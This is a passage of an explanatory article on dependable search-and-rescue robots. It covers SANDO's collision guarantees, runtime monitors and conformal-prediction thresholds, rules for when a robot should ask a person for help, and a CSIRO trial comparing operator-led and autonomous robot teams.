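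An obstacle with a top speed v could be anywhere within v × t of its starting point after t seconds. Suppose an obstacle in the middle of a 6-metre-wide corridor can move at 2 metres per second, and the drone plans 1.5 seconds ahead. The obstacle could move 3 metres either way, so the drone would have to treat the whole corridor as blocked, even if the obstacle never moves. SANDO reduces this problem by dividing the planning time into slices. With five slices of 0.3 seconds, it would enlarge the obstacle by only 0.6 metres in the first slice and by the full 3 metres only in the last, so the drone might get past before the obstacle could reach its path.

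Kota Kondo, who led the work, says in New Atlas' *MIT’s drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* that the planner needs to know only the obstacles' top speed. The paper's proof also assumes that the error in locating each obstacle stays within a known limit, that the software doesn't underestimate an obstacle's size, that the drone follows its planned path exactly, and that any moving obstacle it isn't yet tracking is in unobserved space.

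In the main simulations, the drone had to cross a forest about 100 metres long, where roughly 65% of the obstacles were moving. Each figure below is the share of ten runs that succeeded. EGO-Swarm2, the best of the three rival planners, penalises collisions instead of forbidding them.

| Planner and its information | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDO, true obstacle positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
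| SANDO without time slices, true positions | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| EGO-Swarm2, true positions and future movements | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| SANDO, simulated depth camera only | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to rescue, where a drone won't have the true position of every obstacle. Kondo and colleagues found that most of these failures happened because the software detected an obstacle too late to avoid it. The simulated camera had a narrow field of view, so a drone with a laser scanner that covers all directions might do better.

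The researchers then flew a real drone 12 times among moving obstacles, with all sensing and computing on board. In three flights it avoided a single foam obstacle on a wheeled platform, in one it avoided a walking person, and in eight it crossed an 8 by 20 metre space with five moving obstacles. It never collided, although 12 flights are too few to show that collisions are rare. The software's margin for error was 0.3 metres, but its average error in locating the obstacle was about 0.3 metres in the three foam-obstacle flights and 0.43 metres in the flight with the person. The paper therefore says that the guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware". In one flight, the software began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, and the drone kept to the old one in the meantime.

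SANDO's assumed limit on obstacle speed is also a problem for use in disasters. In these flights the limit was 0.6 metres per second, and the person walked at about 0.5, well under half of a normal walking pace. Falling masonry exceeds 0.6 metres per second after a drop of about two centimetres, and 6 metres per second after two metres. A planner that allowed for that higher speed over the next 1.5 seconds would have to stay more than 9 metres away from anything that might fall, which would rule out most of the inside of a collapsed building.

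### The cost of caution

Planning further ahead can make a robot fail more often. In the simulation with 200 obstacles and a depth camera, SANDO succeeded in 40% of runs when it planned 2 or 3 metres ahead, 20% at 4 metres and 10% at 5 or 6 metres. A longer plan gives the obstacles more time to move, which narrows the corridor, and it takes longer to compute. The percentages are rough because each distance was tested in only ten runs, but the measured computing times fit this explanation.

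Kondo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *MIGHTY* that planners with strict limits often rely on commercial software and need substantial computing power. SANDO's drone was large and heavy because it carried its computer. The weight made the drone less agile, which made it harder to follow the planned path as closely as SANDO's guarantee assumes.

Caution takes time even when planning needs little computing. Kondo also worked on Robust MADER, an earlier planner for several drones in the same airspace. Each drone keeps to its old path while it computes a new one, then spends a fixed period checking for messages from the others before it commits. If it finds a conflict, it starts again. According to MIT's LIDS laboratory, the wait has to be longer if the drones are far apart or the surroundings interfere with communication. The news site DroneDJ reports that the drones had no collisions in the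 trials but took somewhat longer to finish. In rubble that blocks radio signals, the wait could become long enough to matter to a trapped person.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Many newer robots use learned policies, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into movements. Vision-language-action models, a prominent type, also take instructions in ordinary language. Engineers can't tell by inspecting such a network which conditions it will handle, so they add a runtime monitor, a program that triggers a fallback if the robot's input or behaviour becomes unusual while it is working. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that robots will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations outside the laboratory, however capable their policies become.

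Some monitors measure how far the current situation is from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the values in the network's last layer. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses a distance in units of the training data's own spread. If one value averaged 0.4 in training with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a reading of 0.9 is five standard deviations away. For many values at once, the distance is

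√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x holds the current values, μ their training averages and Σ their covariances, so that the formula also allows for values that usually rise and fall together. The method needs no examples of failure, which is a practical advantage when each example might be a wrecked robot. Seligmann and colleagues combine it with another detector that catches different failures. In simulated and real tests, the combination often did better than much more expensive methods.

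A robot can also fail in surroundings that look ordinary, for instance by repeating a movement that achieves nothing. Sentinel, a monitor in the thesis, checks for such failures by giving a vision-language model video of the robot at work and asking whether the task is progressing.

Every monitor needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and researchers often set it by conformal prediction. Suppose engineers record the monitor's highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. At that 5% rate, however, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent tasks is 64%. Engineers also can't tell from the 5% limit how many real failures the monitor will miss.

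Requiring "the same conditions" is a serious limitation, because monitors are most useful when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated only on familiar runs can warn late or not at all after a shift. Its remedy is to train the detector on altered versions of the images and instructions. After a shift, this detector's warnings were more reliable than those of an earlier method called SAFE, and altering both the images and the instructions helped more than altering only one. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs also outperformed one trained, at greater expense, on real runs.

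These experiments are encouraging, but the robots were handling objects, and moving through rubble may be harder to monitor. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images would probably have missed the bog in the *ForEnt* data because the bog looked like firm ground. It might also have stopped the robot for a strange but harmless pattern of light.

### When stopping is dangerous

The usual fallback is to stop, but stopping is safe only if the robot can stay where it is. When SANDO can't find a new path, the drone follows the old one to its end and hovers. The safety proof covers the hover only until the planning period ends, after which an obstacle could hit the drone. Kondo and colleagues mention a method that keeps a drone safe indefinitely by letting it fly away, but it works only if the drone is faster than every obstacle and has open space around it. They regard the problem as unsolved for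 cluttered places.

Suppose a ground robot reaches an unfamiliar floor under an unstable ceiling. Continuing carries a 10% risk of losing the robot, while standing still exposes it to falling debris at a rate of 0.5 destructive hits per hour. Under the constant-rate formula, the risk from waiting also reaches 10% after about 12.6 minutes. Stopping therefore makes sense only if, before then, the robot will get information that reduces the risk of continuing by more than the wait adds.

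Other fallbacks also work only under certain conditions. Retreating requires an open route, which ANYmal 1 did not have. Landing requires clear ground and may leave a drone where nobody can recover it. Asking a person for help requires a radio link and someone with time to answer. A robot that stops on a staircase may be safe but block the rescuers behind it. Engineers should therefore give a robot several fallbacks and have it check which are possible before it chooses one.

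### Guarantees or adaptation?

Engineers can learn more from a failure when a planner has a guarantee, which is a good reason to prefer one. SANDO's proof lists its assumptions, so Kondo and colleagues could trace most of the simulated failures to late detection and measure how far the real drone exceeded its error margin. A learned policy has no such list, so its developers may not know whether a crash was bad luck or the first sign of a general weakness. A guarantee also lets a rescue team compare the stated speed limit with the hazards at a site before launching the drone.

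Supporters of learned policies can reply that the assumptions behind a guarantee often fail in a disaster, and that a drone whose planner allows for every possibility may never take off. A learned policy might learn from experience that most rubble stays where it is. MIT News reports on drones that flew to targets in forests and cities using liquid neural networks, which continue to adapt to new input. The networks coped with added noise, rotation and blocked views, and did better than many other methods. These are real shifts in conditions, but the researchers chose them, so success there does not establish a limit on how badly a drone might perform in a collapsing building.

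The SANDO simulations suggest combining a strict planner with learned software. When given the true positions of obstacles, the planner succeeded in every run, so a stronger proof about its paths would not have helped. With the depth camera, it failed because it detected obstacles too late, and learned software could help with detection. A strict planner could then use the software's estimates and reject any path that came too close to an obstacle. The bat-inspired drones from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) already use a form of artificial intelligence to navigate through smoke, according to WPI's *Bats Inspire Advance in Aerial Robots* (2026).

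The guarantee would still depend on the errors in those estimates staying within a set limit, and unfamiliar smoke might push them past it without triggering a monitor. For now, guarantees seem most useful for hazards whose top speed can be realistically bounded, such as walking rescuers and other robots. The robot can probably best protect itself from a ceiling that might fall by spending as little time under it as possible.

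## When should a robot ask a person for help?

A help request is a robot's signal that it needs a person to intervene. The robot should send one when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of interrupting:

(p_help − p_alone) × L > c

where p_alone is the probability that it succeeds by itself, p_help is the probability that it succeeds with help, L is the loss if it fails, and c is the cost of the interruption. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of mission time.

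Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of crossing a rubble pile alone, a failure would delay the team by 20 minutes, and interrupting a person for help would delay it by 2. An expert would raise the chance to 90%, which saves 0.30 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the robot should ask one. A novice would raise it to 65%, which saves only 1 minute, so the robot should try alone if only a novice is available. If a failure would delay the team by more than 40 minutes, the robot should ask even a novice. The delay could easily be that long if the robot might block the only route to a casualty.

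The rule's inputs are hard to estimate. If the robot's software estimates an 85% chance of success when the true chance is 60%, asking the expert seems to save only 1 minute, so the robot doesn't ask. The helper's value is also uncertain. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced people waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts guided it away from trouble, but the others often caused detours by putting waypoints in the wrong place. The scenario affected the timing and placement of interventions more than expertise did, so a person's experience is only a rough guide to how much they can help at a particular spot.

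### Measuring the robot's doubt

Much research on help requests focuses on the robot's own uncertainty. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan their next step with a large language model. Language models can be confidently wrong, so their raw probabilities are a poor estimate of p_alone. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, which engineers also use to set alarm thresholds for runtime monitors.

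The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each letter a probability. Before the robot goes to work, engineers run this procedure on a set of calibration cases for which they know the right answer. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The engineers sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the score in position k as the threshold:

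k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

Here n is the number of calibration cases, ε is the error limit, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and a 15% error limit, 101 × 0.85 = 85.85, so the threshold is the 86th smallest score.

Suppose that score is 0.70. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 80% to the left passage and 15% to the right, only the left one remains and the robot takes it. If the model gives them 55% and 40%, both remain and the robot asks a person to choose.

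The error limit holds if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it is among the lowest 86 is 86/101, or just over 85%, and in all those cases the right option is in the robot's set. The limit holds even if the language model's confidence scores are unreliable, though the robot then has to ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an older model, was biased towards options D and E. KnowNo still met its target with that model, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a better model.

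The guarantee covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. Ren and colleagues tested a real robot in an office kitchen with the error limit set at 15%. It chose a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. In another test, with a 25% error limit, a robot arm sorted toy food. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help, but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the robot probably asked for help more often than it would in ordinary use.

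*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) bases the options on what the robot can physically do. The software generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each, describes the results in words and uses a vision-language model to judge which one fits the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If several results seem to fit, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements. This distinction is useful because an operator can answer "left or right?" in seconds but may need minutes to steer a robot over rubble.

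Engineers can also calibrate the threshold for asking for help using the failure rate of the whole task. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues did this for simulated robot arms in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They tried many thresholds, kept those that passed a statistical test of the failure rate, and chose the one that led to the fewest requests for help. Average task success was 9 to 11 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that never asked for help.

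The test is strict. If engineers try ten thresholds on 100 tasks each and accept a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, a threshold passes a 15% failure limit only if the robot fails at most six of the 100 tasks. Because a request for help changes everything that happens after it, the engineers also have to repeat every task for every threshold. Those 1,000 runs are practical in simulation but hardly practical in real rubble.

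### When the new cases are different

The argument about ranks fails if the new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. Suppose dust in a collapsed building lowers the probability that the language model gives to the right passage, so that 30% of the new scores exceed the threshold instead of 15%. The error rate has doubled, and the method gives the operator no warning.

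*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an upper limit on this damage. If d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any one event, the error limit rises from ε to at most

ε + (n/(n + 1)) × (2d − d²)

With 100 cases, a 15% limit and d = 0.1, it can reach 34%. The shift matters only if it changes the robot's errors, so a robot that starts further from the obstacles might be as reliable as before. But a rescue team cannot measure d for a building that no robot has entered.

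Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested such a shift with programs that follow written directions through scans of real buildings. One wrong turn affects every later decision, so they scored each calibration route by its worst step. They wanted the set of possible moves to include the right one at every step of a route. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes that achieved this was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When the test routes were in unfamiliar buildings, the share fell below the target in five of the six combinations of program and dataset. A collapsed building would probably differ more from the calibration data than these intact ones did.

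Newer methods relax the requirement that new cases resemble old ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to estimate how much the guarantee has weakened and to reduce that loss. This could suit a search robot, which collects many images in a new building but has nobody to label them.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) instead adjust the threshold while the robot works. If the target error rate is 10%, each error revealed by a person's feedback raises the threshold by 0.9 of a step, and each success lowers it by 0.1. The increases and decreases balance when one decision in ten is wrong, whatever the conditions. A higher threshold widens the range of possible actions, so the robot asks for help more often. The method also corrects for people giving feedback only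 some of the time. In a test with a robot arm, the person switched from wiping in straight lines to wiping in zigzags, and the robot asked for more help than it did with an older method.

This guarantee applies only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the step is 0.1 and a person gives feedback on every decision, their formula guarantees an error rate within 11/T of the target after T decisions. That is within 5 percentage points after 220 decisions, but only within 55 points after 20, which is too wide a margin to be useful to a rescue team. The method also relies on errors to adjust, and a robot working in rubble may not survive many of them.

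None of these methods can guarantee an error rate for a short mission in an unfamiliar building. Conformal prediction still gives the robot a consistent way to decide which situations are doubtful enough to ask about, but the team should not treat the 15% as a forecast.

### Estimating whether help will be useful

A robot can be very uncertain in a place where the operator can't help either. Jiang, Paris and colleagues therefore trained a robot to consider how useful a person's intervention was likely to be (*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 2026, from the Australian research agency CSIRO). The robot's task was to explore an area, and a remote operator could help by placing waypoints.

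The robot learned its policy offline, from recorded data, without trying new behaviour during training. The data came from 134 simulated episodes in tunnel-like surroundings, with simulated interventions based on a study of 27 people. The policy is a neural network that takes in the robot's recent speed, movement and exploration progress, the time since its last request, and local maps of how hard the ground is to cross. It estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of carrying on, and chooses the option with the higher value.

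The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot will make by itself, which corresponds roughly to p_alone, and how much progress is likely to follow an intervention, judged from similar moments in the recordings. These predictions do not directly determine the decision, but learning them helped the network pick out relevant information.

During training, the policy gained a point when the explored area grew and lost one when it didn't. It earned between 6 and 11 points for a request that led to a useful intervention. It lost a point for a request that led to a useless intervention, and for an unanswered request if the robot then made progress anyway. The scoring deducts nothing for the operator's time when an intervention helps, so it leaves out part of c. A policy trained this way could ask for help that produces only a tiny improvement.

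Jiang and colleagues first compared it with other methods in simulation. The simplest was a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Another had the robot ask for help when predicted autonomous progress was below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness was above 0.2.

| Simulated operators | Fixed rule | Two predictions | Full policy |
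|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 199 m² | 219 m² | 232 m² |
| Novices | 190 m² | 205 m² | 217 m² |

A rule with two conditions therefore achieved more than half of the full policy's gain over the fixed rule, although it still needed a neural network to make the predictions. A rescue team might prefer the two-condition rule because the robot's requests for help would be easier to explain.

The researchers also took 40 moments from the simulations and replayed each one with and without human help. On average, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. This difference is close to a direct measurement of the benefit in the decision rule, because both versions of each moment started under almost the same conditions.

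In the physical trial, 20 participants supervised Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with requests from the learned policy, one with requests from the fixed rule, and one with no requests. They could place a waypoint whenever they thought it necessary. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels.

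| Average per session | Learned policy | Fixed rule | No requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 678 m² | 596 m² | 569 m² |
| Requests | 10.7 | 17.0 | – |
| Requests that led to useful help | 63% | 47% | – |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 39.5 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Trust score | 3.48 | 3.73 | 3.35 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule and 19% more than with no requests, and both differences were statistically significant. It made 37% fewer requests than with the fixed rule. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The time from a request to recovery fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but this difference was not significant.

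Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though the fixed rule had the highest average trust. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people understood its requests easily because they came when the robot had visibly stopped. A trial with 20 people could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that a policy can improve a team's performance without making people trust the robot noticeably more.

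Most of the study's participants were novices, so the evidence that the policy also works well with experts comes from the simulation, where operators always replied at once. The physical trial covered one task in one environment and measured the area explored, not the number of people found. It also did not include the two-condition rule, so it does not show whether the full policy is worth its extra complexity outdoors. Every session had an operator, so it remains unclear whether people improve such missions overall.

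Even so, this is the most relevant evidence here for search and rescue. The policy was trained in simulated tunnels and still worked on a real robot outdoors. It also allowed for imperfect help, whereas KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. This matters in a collapsed building, where an operator who sees only the robot's camera feed will often be wrong.

### Too many requests

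Frequent requests can cause alert fatigue, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or start to ignore them. In the CSIRO trial, requests came about every 35 seconds under the fixed rule. Multiplying the averages suggests that roughly nine requests per session led to no useful help, compared with about four under the learned policy. Because of alert fatigue, the total loss from a needless request can exceed the 2 minutes in the earlier example. If such requests lowered the expert's chance of responding from 90% to 60%, every later request would lose a third of its expected benefit.

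Feliren and colleagues measured how a robot's success rate rises as it asks for help more often. In their simulation, a navigation program asked for help when its set of possible moves exceeded a chosen size, and the helper always gave the right answer. The last two columns below add invented time losses, assuming six decisions per route and 20 minutes lost for each failed route.

| When the program asks | Share of decisions | Routes completed | Average cost at 2 minutes per request | Average cost at 30 seconds per request |
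|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% | 5.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| More than 15 possible moves | 6.4% | 76.9% | 5.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| More than 8 possible moves | 32.3% | 91.1% | 5.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| More than one possible move | 68.7% | 98.8% | 8.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

If each request takes 2 minutes, the program should ask only when it is most uncertain, and asking at every doubt is worse than never asking. If each request takes 30 seconds, asking at every doubt is best. An interface that shortens each request could therefore change how often a robot should ask, even if its navigation stayed the same.

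*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people with everyday tasks, combines accuracy and questions in one score:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This is convenient for comparing methods in a laboratory, but it ignores how serious a failure would be. Asking one question per step halves the score whether a mistake would waste a minute or leave a casualty behind. A rescue team would do better to estimate L and c for its own mission, even roughly.

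The timing of an interruption also affects how disruptive it is. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) describes an experiment in which people did construction tasks while a robot occasionally interrupted them for help. In one condition, a hidden person watched through the robot's camera and chose suitable moments to interrupt. A search robot could similarly hold a minor question until the operator finishes checking an image, if it can safely wait.

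However, fewer requests are not always better, since a well-timed request can save more attention than it takes if the operator would otherwise have to keep checking the robot. Participants in the CSIRO trial said that requests spared them from watching the robot all the time, and they found them most useful when they were focused on the photographs. Their workload was lower with either kind of request than with none.

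### When nobody answers

Requests for help often come in clusters because one event can leave many robots unsure at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on one Saturday, but the requests created a backlog, and some replies came so late that the waiting taxis added to the congestion.

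According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking each other. Operators may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request for help separately. The same could happen to robots in a narrow corridor, and the problem grows with the number of robots.

The decision rule can allow for a late or missing reply. Suppose the expert replies with probability r, and the robot gives up after 3 minutes without an answer. The expected saving is 6r minutes, and the expected time spent asking is 2r + 3(1 − r) minutes. Asking is worthwhile only if r is above 3/7, or about 43%. In a building where radio signals rarely get through, the robot may do better using its own judgement, even when an excellent operator is on duty.

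A robot can also travel back into radio range to ask. If that takes 3 minutes each way, the request takes 8 minutes in total and saves only 6. Asking before losing the signal would be faster, although the robot would then know less about what lies ahead. At that point, it might usefully ask which kinds of risk the operator would accept further in.

The team also has to decide in advance how long the robot should wait for an answer before acting on its own. A time limit might have freed ANYmal 1, which was stuck in a fallback that only the supervisor, who was out of range, could cancel. The limit can be several minutes in a stable corridor, but it should be much shorter where waiting is dangerous.

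## Does a human operator make a robot team more dependable?

A robot that gives up waiting for an answer has to carry on without its operator. Most field trials can't measure how much a team loses when this happens, because an operator is on duty throughout, as in the CSIRO trial of help requests. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) sent robots through the same courses with an operator who could direct them and then without one. The robots and software came from CSIRO Data61, the team that tied with CERBERUS in the Subterranean Challenge, and the tests followed that contest's rules for finding and reporting objects.

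### Twelve paired missions

At an outdoor test site in Brisbane, the researchers rearranged the course on each of three days, using fencing, barriers and barrels to form tunnels and dead ends. Each version held 16 objects, including ropes, helmets, backpacks and one mannequin. Each run lasted 30 minutes and involved three robots, or four in one of the pairs. The robots were either tracked vehicles or four-legged Spots. The two operators each had about 100 hours of experience with the system.

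On each version of the course, each operator first led a run and then watched an autonomous one. When leading, he could steer a robot, set waypoints or mark areas for the robots to explore first. In the autonomous run he could do none of this, even if he saw a robot heading for trouble. He still had to check the robots' images, because the detectors raised many false alarms and somebody had to approve each report. A safety pilot with an emergency stop also followed every robot. The "autonomous" teams therefore depended on people too, and the experiment measured only the value of directing the robots.

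The operator-led teams found 90 of 96 objects and covered about 11% more ground than the autonomous teams. They had two emergency stops, and the autonomous teams had three. The preprint's total of 81 objects for the autonomous teams includes two from Mission 8 that came too late to score; without them, the total is 79. A robot detected one of the two, a rope, 31 seconds before the run ended, but the operator didn't look at the image until 43 seconds after the end.

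The operators did little steering. The robots spent 70% of the mission time in directed autonomy and another 12% working without any direction. The preprint reports teleoperation as 7.6% of mission time in one place and 1.25% in another. It also reports an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds of teleoperation per run, which is about 7% of 30 minutes but only about 2% of the combined time of three robots. The two percentages may therefore be shares of different totals, although neither matches exactly.

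### One blocked passage

The preprint lists when a robot detected each object and when the operator first looked at the image. These times also show each team's progress after 15 minutes. In each cell below, the operator-led run comes first.

| Missions | Found in 30 minutes | Detected by 15 minutes | Checked by 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 / 15 | 13 / 10 | 11 / 9 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 / 13 | 12 / 13 | 10 / 13 |
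| 5 and 6 | 14 / 7 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 / 14 | 9 / 7 | 5 / 7 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 / 14 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 6 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 / 16 | 7 / 7 | 6 / 6 |
| Total | 90 / 79 | 57 / 49 | 46 / 47 |

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven objects of the 11-object gap between the final scores. Without them, the score would be 76 to 72 out of 80. The researchers had added an obstacle that narrowed a passage. In Mission 6 a robot got through, but its software failed to create a new task on the far side, so it didn't go on. The operator said afterwards that he could have solved the problem by steering the robot a little further or setting a couple of waypoints. A safety pilot also had to stop one of the three robots for about seven minutes after it pulled on some fencing.

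In Mission 8, autonomous robots found 14 objects on the same course. Two autonomous runs therefore differed by as much as the operator-led and autonomous runs in the unlucky pair, so it is hard to tell whether the result of Mission 6 was due to the lack of an operator or to bad luck.

Excluding Mission 6 as an outlier would still be a mistake, because much of an operator's job is getting robots out of such situations. The average gain from having an operator was 0.8 objects per run in the other five pairs, and seven in Mission 6, the blocked one. If these averages held elsewhere and one run in 20 were blocked, the expected gain would be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 7, or 1.1 objects. If half of the runs were blocked, it would be 3.9. One blocked run out of six gives little idea of how often runs would be blocked, even at this test site.

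The halfway counts are better evidence for the operator. The robots had detected eight more objects in the operator-led runs, and no pair contributed more than three to that lead. The operator-led teams were ahead in four pairs, level in one and behind in one. Autonomous robots often reached the same places later. This did not lower their final score if they arrived within 30 minutes, but a bleeding casualty might not survive that long.

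The emergency stops are much weaker evidence. Only five were counted, three in the autonomous runs and two in the operator-led runs, so classifying a single event differently could reverse the result. One event in the autonomous runs was a fall after which nobody pressed the stop, and one in the operator-led runs was a precaution when a robot tried to climb a steep ramp. The preprint reports one stop per 563 robot-minutes with an operator and one per 371 without. Those rates imply more than 1,100 robot-minutes in each condition, but the design allows for only 570.

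### Faster robots, slower checking

The last column of the table shows that the operators' advantage disappeared before anyone could use it. After 15 minutes, the operators had looked at images of 46 objects in the runs they led and 47 in the runs they watched. They had yet to look at another 11 detected objects in the runs they led and two in the runs they watched. Over the full runs, operators took an average of 1 minute and 43 seconds to first look at an image when they were leading, compared with 1 minute and 8 seconds when they weren't. They then took another 1 minute and 41 seconds to send the report when leading, compared with 31 seconds when watching.

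Mission 1 had the longest delay. A robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the run, and he reported the mannequin at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In Mission 2, an autonomous robot took more than three and a half minutes longer to detect the same mannequin, yet the report went out six minutes earlier. In the 2025 round of its Triage Challenge, DARPA gave three bonus points for a casualty reported in the first five minutes, two for the next five minutes and one for the five after that. Under those rules, the delay in Mission 1 would have reduced the bonus from three points to one.

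That case was exceptional. In the other five pairs, operators looked at the mannequin about 27 seconds sooner on average when they were leading. The comparison of checking speeds is also flawed because the operator-led run always came first. When an operator watched the autonomous run, he had already seen most of the objects in the same places and could probably recognize them faster. Robinson and colleagues also note that rapid checking was not part of the operators' normal work.

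A better interface could shorten some of these delays. The detector had already labelled the mannequin as a survivor, so the software could have moved that image to the top of the list. CSIRO Data61 had earlier reduced the number of reports by having each robot keep track of the objects it detected, which let the team keep the detectors sensitive without giving the operator too many candidates to check. A second person could also check the images, but a rescue service might then need two trained people instead of one.

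Both operators reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they were leading. One explained that he couldn't do anything else once he picked up the joystick, and in one run he would have had to choose between two robots that needed him at the same time. Two people are too few to show much about operators in general, but his reason would apply to most of them.

### When intervention does harm

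One operator described an earlier run in a cave where he and his colleague lost confidence in the autonomous software. They took over, made the robots roll over and damaged the hardware. This is an anecdote from an interview, so it doesn't show how often such damage happens. Robinson and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. That figure is weaker evidence against operators than it looks, because people steer most rescue robots and so are involved in most of what the robots do, including their successes.

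The software on these robots needs time to plan and limits a robot's speed according to its distance from the planned path. Manual control with a joystick bypasses both, which makes it faster but also more dangerous. The operator may also know less than the software about the robot's condition. One operator said that when a motor failed, he couldn't tell until he noticed that the robot hadn't moved.

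Operators sometimes step in when the robot doesn't need it. One operator wasn't sure whether he had intervened more during a run because he was in a bad mood or because the course was harder. An operator who switched to manual control near the end of another run mentioned "panic" when asked why. In Mission 8, an operator watched the robots get through a tight doorway by themselves and thought he would probably have done more damage by taking over.

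The decision rule for help requests covers such cases if p_help can be lower than p_alone. In the rubble-pile example, a narrow camera view and a slow radio link might cut the robot's chance of success with an expert's help from 90% to 50%, below its 60% chance alone. The expert would then do harm by taking over, even if they had nothing else to do.

Directing a robot only occasionally seems to avoid much of this harm. In *I call shotgun!*, an older study in which more than 100 novices worked with a search robot, performance was better when the robot drove and the person supported it than the other way round. It was best when people concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

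Robinson and colleagues also found little operator involvement in four one-hour runs that the CSIRO team had made earlier in natural caves. The operators steered for about two minutes per run, mostly to send robots to new areas. The teams found 16 of 44 objects (36%), and the operators identified two of those by studying the map, so interpreting what the robots have already recorded may be as useful as steering them. In Brisbane, the autonomous robots found 82% of the objects in half the time without an operator. The cave runs used earlier software, but the gap suggests that the site can matter far more than the presence of an operator.

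### How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who supervises several robots has to keep switching between them while also following the mission as a whole. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* explains that more autonomy helps because the operator can leave each robot alone for longer. In the simplest case, the largest number of robots that one person can serve is

N = (t_alone + t_attention) / t_attention

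where t_alone is how long a robot can work before it needs attention, and t_attention is how long the operator then spends on it. If a robot works for three minutes and then needs 30 seconds, N is 3.5/0.5, or seven. If checking images takes up half of the operator's time, N falls to three. On rougher ground, where each robot works for only one minute at a time, it falls to one. An operator could therefore have a manageable team at the entrance to a building and an unmanageable one in the rubble inside.

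Even these limits are too optimistic, because robots don't get into trouble at regular intervals. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly, the average wait for attention is

t_attention × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that the robots take up. With 30-second requests, the average wait is 30 seconds when the operator is busy half of the time, 2 minutes at 80% and 4.5 minutes at 90%. A team that keeps its operator almost fully occupied will have robots standing idle, possibly in places where waiting is dangerous.

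Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work that puts an operator's practical limit at four to eight partly autonomous robots, usually with only one under direct control when the task is complex. Their own operators were more cautious. One thought four would be the limit for a half-hour run on a course of that size, and an operator also said that nobody can closely manage each robot in a team of four to six. CERBERUS had four walking robots in the Subterranean final, and its supervisor still went 18 minutes without scoring while he worked through false gas reports.

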